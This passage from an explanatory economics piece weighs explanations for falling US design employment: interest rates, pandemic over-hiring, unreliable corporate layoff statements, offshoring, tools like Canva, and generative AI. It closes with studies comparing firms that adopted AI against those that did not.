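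The interest-rate explanation is weaker after 2024, because the payroll gap has kept widening well after rates peaked. High rates should also hurt interface designers in software companies more than graphic designers, who work for all sorts of employers. Yet interface designers' median pay rose by 6% in the year to May 2025. This is only weak evidence, since pay responds slowly to a weak market.

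Over-hiring in 2021 and 2022 is a popular explanation among designers, and Deshmukh uses it to explain the slump in UX hiring. A company that went from ten designers to fifteen during the pandemic and then back to ten has cut a third of its design staff since the peak, even though its long-run demand for design hasn't changed. Over-hiring probably accounts for many of the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. It explains later declines less well, because a correction should stop once staffing is back to normal. The position of young workers in exposed occupations had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, and it has since fallen well below that. Nobody has shown whether the same is true of young designers.

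Companies' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. SIEPR reports that economists and industry leaders are sceptical of firms that blame layoffs on AI, since some want to free up cash for AI investment or correct earlier hiring. Human resources executives say AI's effects are easier to see in merged roles and in jobs that companies decide not to fill, which companies don't announce.

A company that has learned to work remotely with a designer in another city may find it easy to offshore the work. It may also see less point in hiring a beginner, who learns more slowly at a distance. The freelance evidence gives some reason to doubt that offshoring explains much of designers' losses. If American companies were sending design work to cheap freelancers abroad, those freelancers should be getting more work at steadier prices, and design posts on the global platforms should be rising. Hasan's interviewees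 described the reverse. But platforms record only one kind of offshoring, and a company that opens a design office in Poland or India would not appear there.

Graphic design also had problems before generative AI. For years, Canva and similar services have let people without training make decent posters, and the number of desktop publishers, who format pages for print, fell from 4,000 to 3,350 in a year. Some of the fall in graphic design jobs would probably have happened without AI. But the drop in the year to May 2025 was steep for a slow trend, and by then AI was good enough to be a plausible cause.

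One way to separate these causes is to compare companies that adopted AI with companies that did not. SIEPR describes a study by the payments company Ramp in which firms that bought AI services increased their total employment by 10% over the next two years. Those firms may already have been growing, or may have taken business from competitors, as the French manufacturers with robots did. SIEPR also describes a large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to their employers' records. It found that people's tasks had changed but that their employment, hours and earnings so far had not. A similar study of designers would also need to count the developers and product managers who now draw screens. Otherwise, a company that cut its design team but produced more design would look the same as one that cut its team because it wanted less design.
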